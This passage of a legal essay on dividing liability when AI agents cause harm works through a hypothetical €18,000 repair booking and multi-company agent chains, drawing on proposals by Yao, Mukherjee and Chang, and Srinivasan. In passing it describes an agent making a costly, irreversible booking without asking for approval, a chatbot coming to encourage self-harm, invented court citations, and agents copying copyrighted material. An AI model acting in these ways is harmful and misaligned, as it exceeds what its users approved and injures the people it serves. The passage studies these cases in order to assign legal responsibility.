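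A case like the chauffeur's could arise with AI agents. Suppose the tenant had reported her leak through the operator's app and accepted terms requiring her to indemnify the operator for anything the agent did. If the operator could use those terms to take back her compensation, her right to it would be worthless. A court should refuse to enforce the terms for the same reason.

The agency's indemnity is harder to challenge, because the agency is a business and the landlord is paid whether or not the indemnity is enforced. *Autoclenz* left the rules for ordinary commercial contracts unchanged, so unequal bargaining power alone would probably not defeat it. Block's comparison with insurance only partly supports enforcement, because an insurer charges for the risk and can inspect it, whereas the agency clicked "accept" and could not inspect the model. The case for refusing enforcement is strongest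 when only the operator could have prevented the loss. That argument would not help the agency, which could have switched on approvals, but it would help a customer whose operator had locked that setting.

### Setting the shares

A court cannot derive shares such as 20%, 50% and 30% from causation alone. An approval step or a €500 limit would have prevented the whole €18,000 loss, and withholding the update might have too, so each of the three parties could be said to have caused all of it. The court has to compare their fault by looking at what each knew and how easily it could have prevented the booking, which is close to Kolt's criterion of ability to prevent harm.

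Yao proposes to structure this comparison by the type of interaction between the person and the AI system. There are three types, one of which has two forms.

| Interaction | Yao's example | Legal doctrine | Effect on the user's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls each step | A calculator or text editor | Product defects and failure to warn | The supplier is liable if the tool or its warnings were defective |
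| Joint planning: the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | Low, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning: the AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers who filed court decisions invented by ChatGPT | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the AI showed its sources and uncertainty |
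| Autonomous drift: the agent departs from any plan the person endorsed | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | An employee's "frolic", with strict product liability for the developer | None |

Yao proposes that courts classify the step that caused the harm by using logs to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

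In the bathroom repair case, the log would link the agency's goal to the €18,000 booking, which the agent made within its permissions but without asking. This is joint planning in which the agent chose the means. Yao's approach would reduce the agency's share of liability because the agency did not choose the builder or approve the price. Yao would increase the share of a user who knowingly switched the agent to autonomous mode after a clear warning, but the agency only left the default setting unchanged.

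This helps separate the user's fault from the suppliers', but it doesn't help divide fault among the suppliers. In the Davos case, Yao concludes that "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable, without choosing among them. For the repair, that could support assigning 70% to the developer and operator together, but a court would still need another reason to split it into 20% and 50%.

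In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) offer a method that covers more of the companies. They use three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals is a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They then place these features in a causal graph, which maps how developers, companies that adapt models, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use the graph to trace and apportion culpability.

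A graph of the repair would have one arrow from the developer's update to the model, another from the operator's "book promptly" instruction to the agent, and a third from the agency's goal. It would also have to show the missing approval step and the missing limit. Drawing it would make the court consider the developer and operator separately, which Yao's categories do not require. But an arrow does not show how much one thing influenced another. The safety design is the most useful of the three features for setting shares, because the court can ask who could have added each missing safeguard and at what cost.

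Records can then shift the shares. In the ESSG case, the payroll software repeatedly warned the clerk about the missing overtime. She dismissed the warnings for more than a year, and the court relied on this to find ESSG reckless. If the operator's software warned the agency that nobody was checking large bookings, and the agency's staff dismissed the warning, the agency should bear more than 30%. If no warning appeared, the operator should bear more than 50%.

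No method will show that the right figure is 30% rather than 35%. Under joint and several liability, a mistake in the percentages costs the companies money, not the victim. Suppose the operator is insolvent and the court wrongly shifts ten percentage points of fault from the agency to the operator. That mistake costs the landlord €1,800 under several-only liability and nothing under joint and several liability.

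### Harm among several companies' agents

One company's agent can now pass work to agents built by others. Srinivasan considers a request that passes from company X's agent to company Y's and then to company Z's. The harm comes from the agents' interaction, and no single output explains it. The first agent may choose the others while it runs, in which case no person has chosen the combination. The user's business may not know which agents took part.

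Existing doctrines fit this case badly. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, and an employer's liability depends on identifying who authorised the work. The rules for joint wrongdoers might apply, but a court cannot divide fault among the three companies without a record of what passed between their agents. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but that rule does not determine which company should pay.

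Suppose the letting platform's agent asks a second company's agent to price the bathroom repair, and that agent asks a third company's agent for a diagnosis. The first agent passes on the tenant's message. The second shortens it to "urgent damp, health risk". The third recommends assuming the worst, the second prices a new bathroom, and the first accepts. Each agent responded fairly reasonably to what it received. If nobody recorded the messages between them, the landlord can prove only that his agency's request ended in an €18,000 bill.

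Yao's questions could mislead a court here. Yao treats a step as autonomous drift if no logged chain connects it to the user's goal, so an ordinary mistake could look like drift if the middle of the chain is missing. "The developer" would then be strictly liable, but at least three companies could fit that description. Yao would also draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the missing log. That works well if one company failed to keep its part, but it does not help divide the loss if all three failed. Yao accepts that evidence from several agents will be more complicated.

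Mukherjee and Chang designed their graph partly for systems with several agents. In their example, a user asks a "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The graph suits this case because every ScraperBot can be traced back to CreatorBot, and so to the people who decided what CreatorBot could launch. In the letting example, three companies built their agents independently, so the agents have no common origin, and without records a court could not draw the arrows between the agents. The court could still inspect each agent's safety design and ask, for example, why the first agent could accept a price from a stranger's agent without a check.

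Srinivasan proposes three legal changes. Regulators would require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would carry a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. Legislators would set rules for dividing liability when agents from different companies combine without a person's direct approval. Technical standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions are under development, but no law requires companies to use them.

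Even with better records, a court would need a rule for allocating the loss. The records would show that the second agent dropped the details of the leak and the third assumed the worst, but perhaps neither error would have mattered without the other. The court would then know exactly what happened but have no obvious way to divide the loss.

Srinivasan mentions three possible rules: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. Proportional liability is the worst for the landlord when nobody can prove the proportions. Even if the court split the loss equally, he would have to collect €6,000 from each of three companies, two of which he had never heard of. Joint and several liability would let him collect the full €18,000 from any one of them, but that could be a small diagnostic service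 that contributed only one cautious sentence.

The presumption helps the landlord by giving him a defendant he can find. The company behind the coordinating agent can also restrict which agents it contacts and refuse any that keep no records. It should have to pay him in full and then be free to claim contribution from the others, in equal shares unless someone can prove a fairer division. The company would then bear the cost of poor records, so it would have good reason to insist on better ones. This could still be unfair to a small operator whose agent made a sensible request to a specialist that then behaved recklessly. The operator would have to pay first and prove the specialist's fault afterwards, and might recover nothing if the specialist were insolvent.
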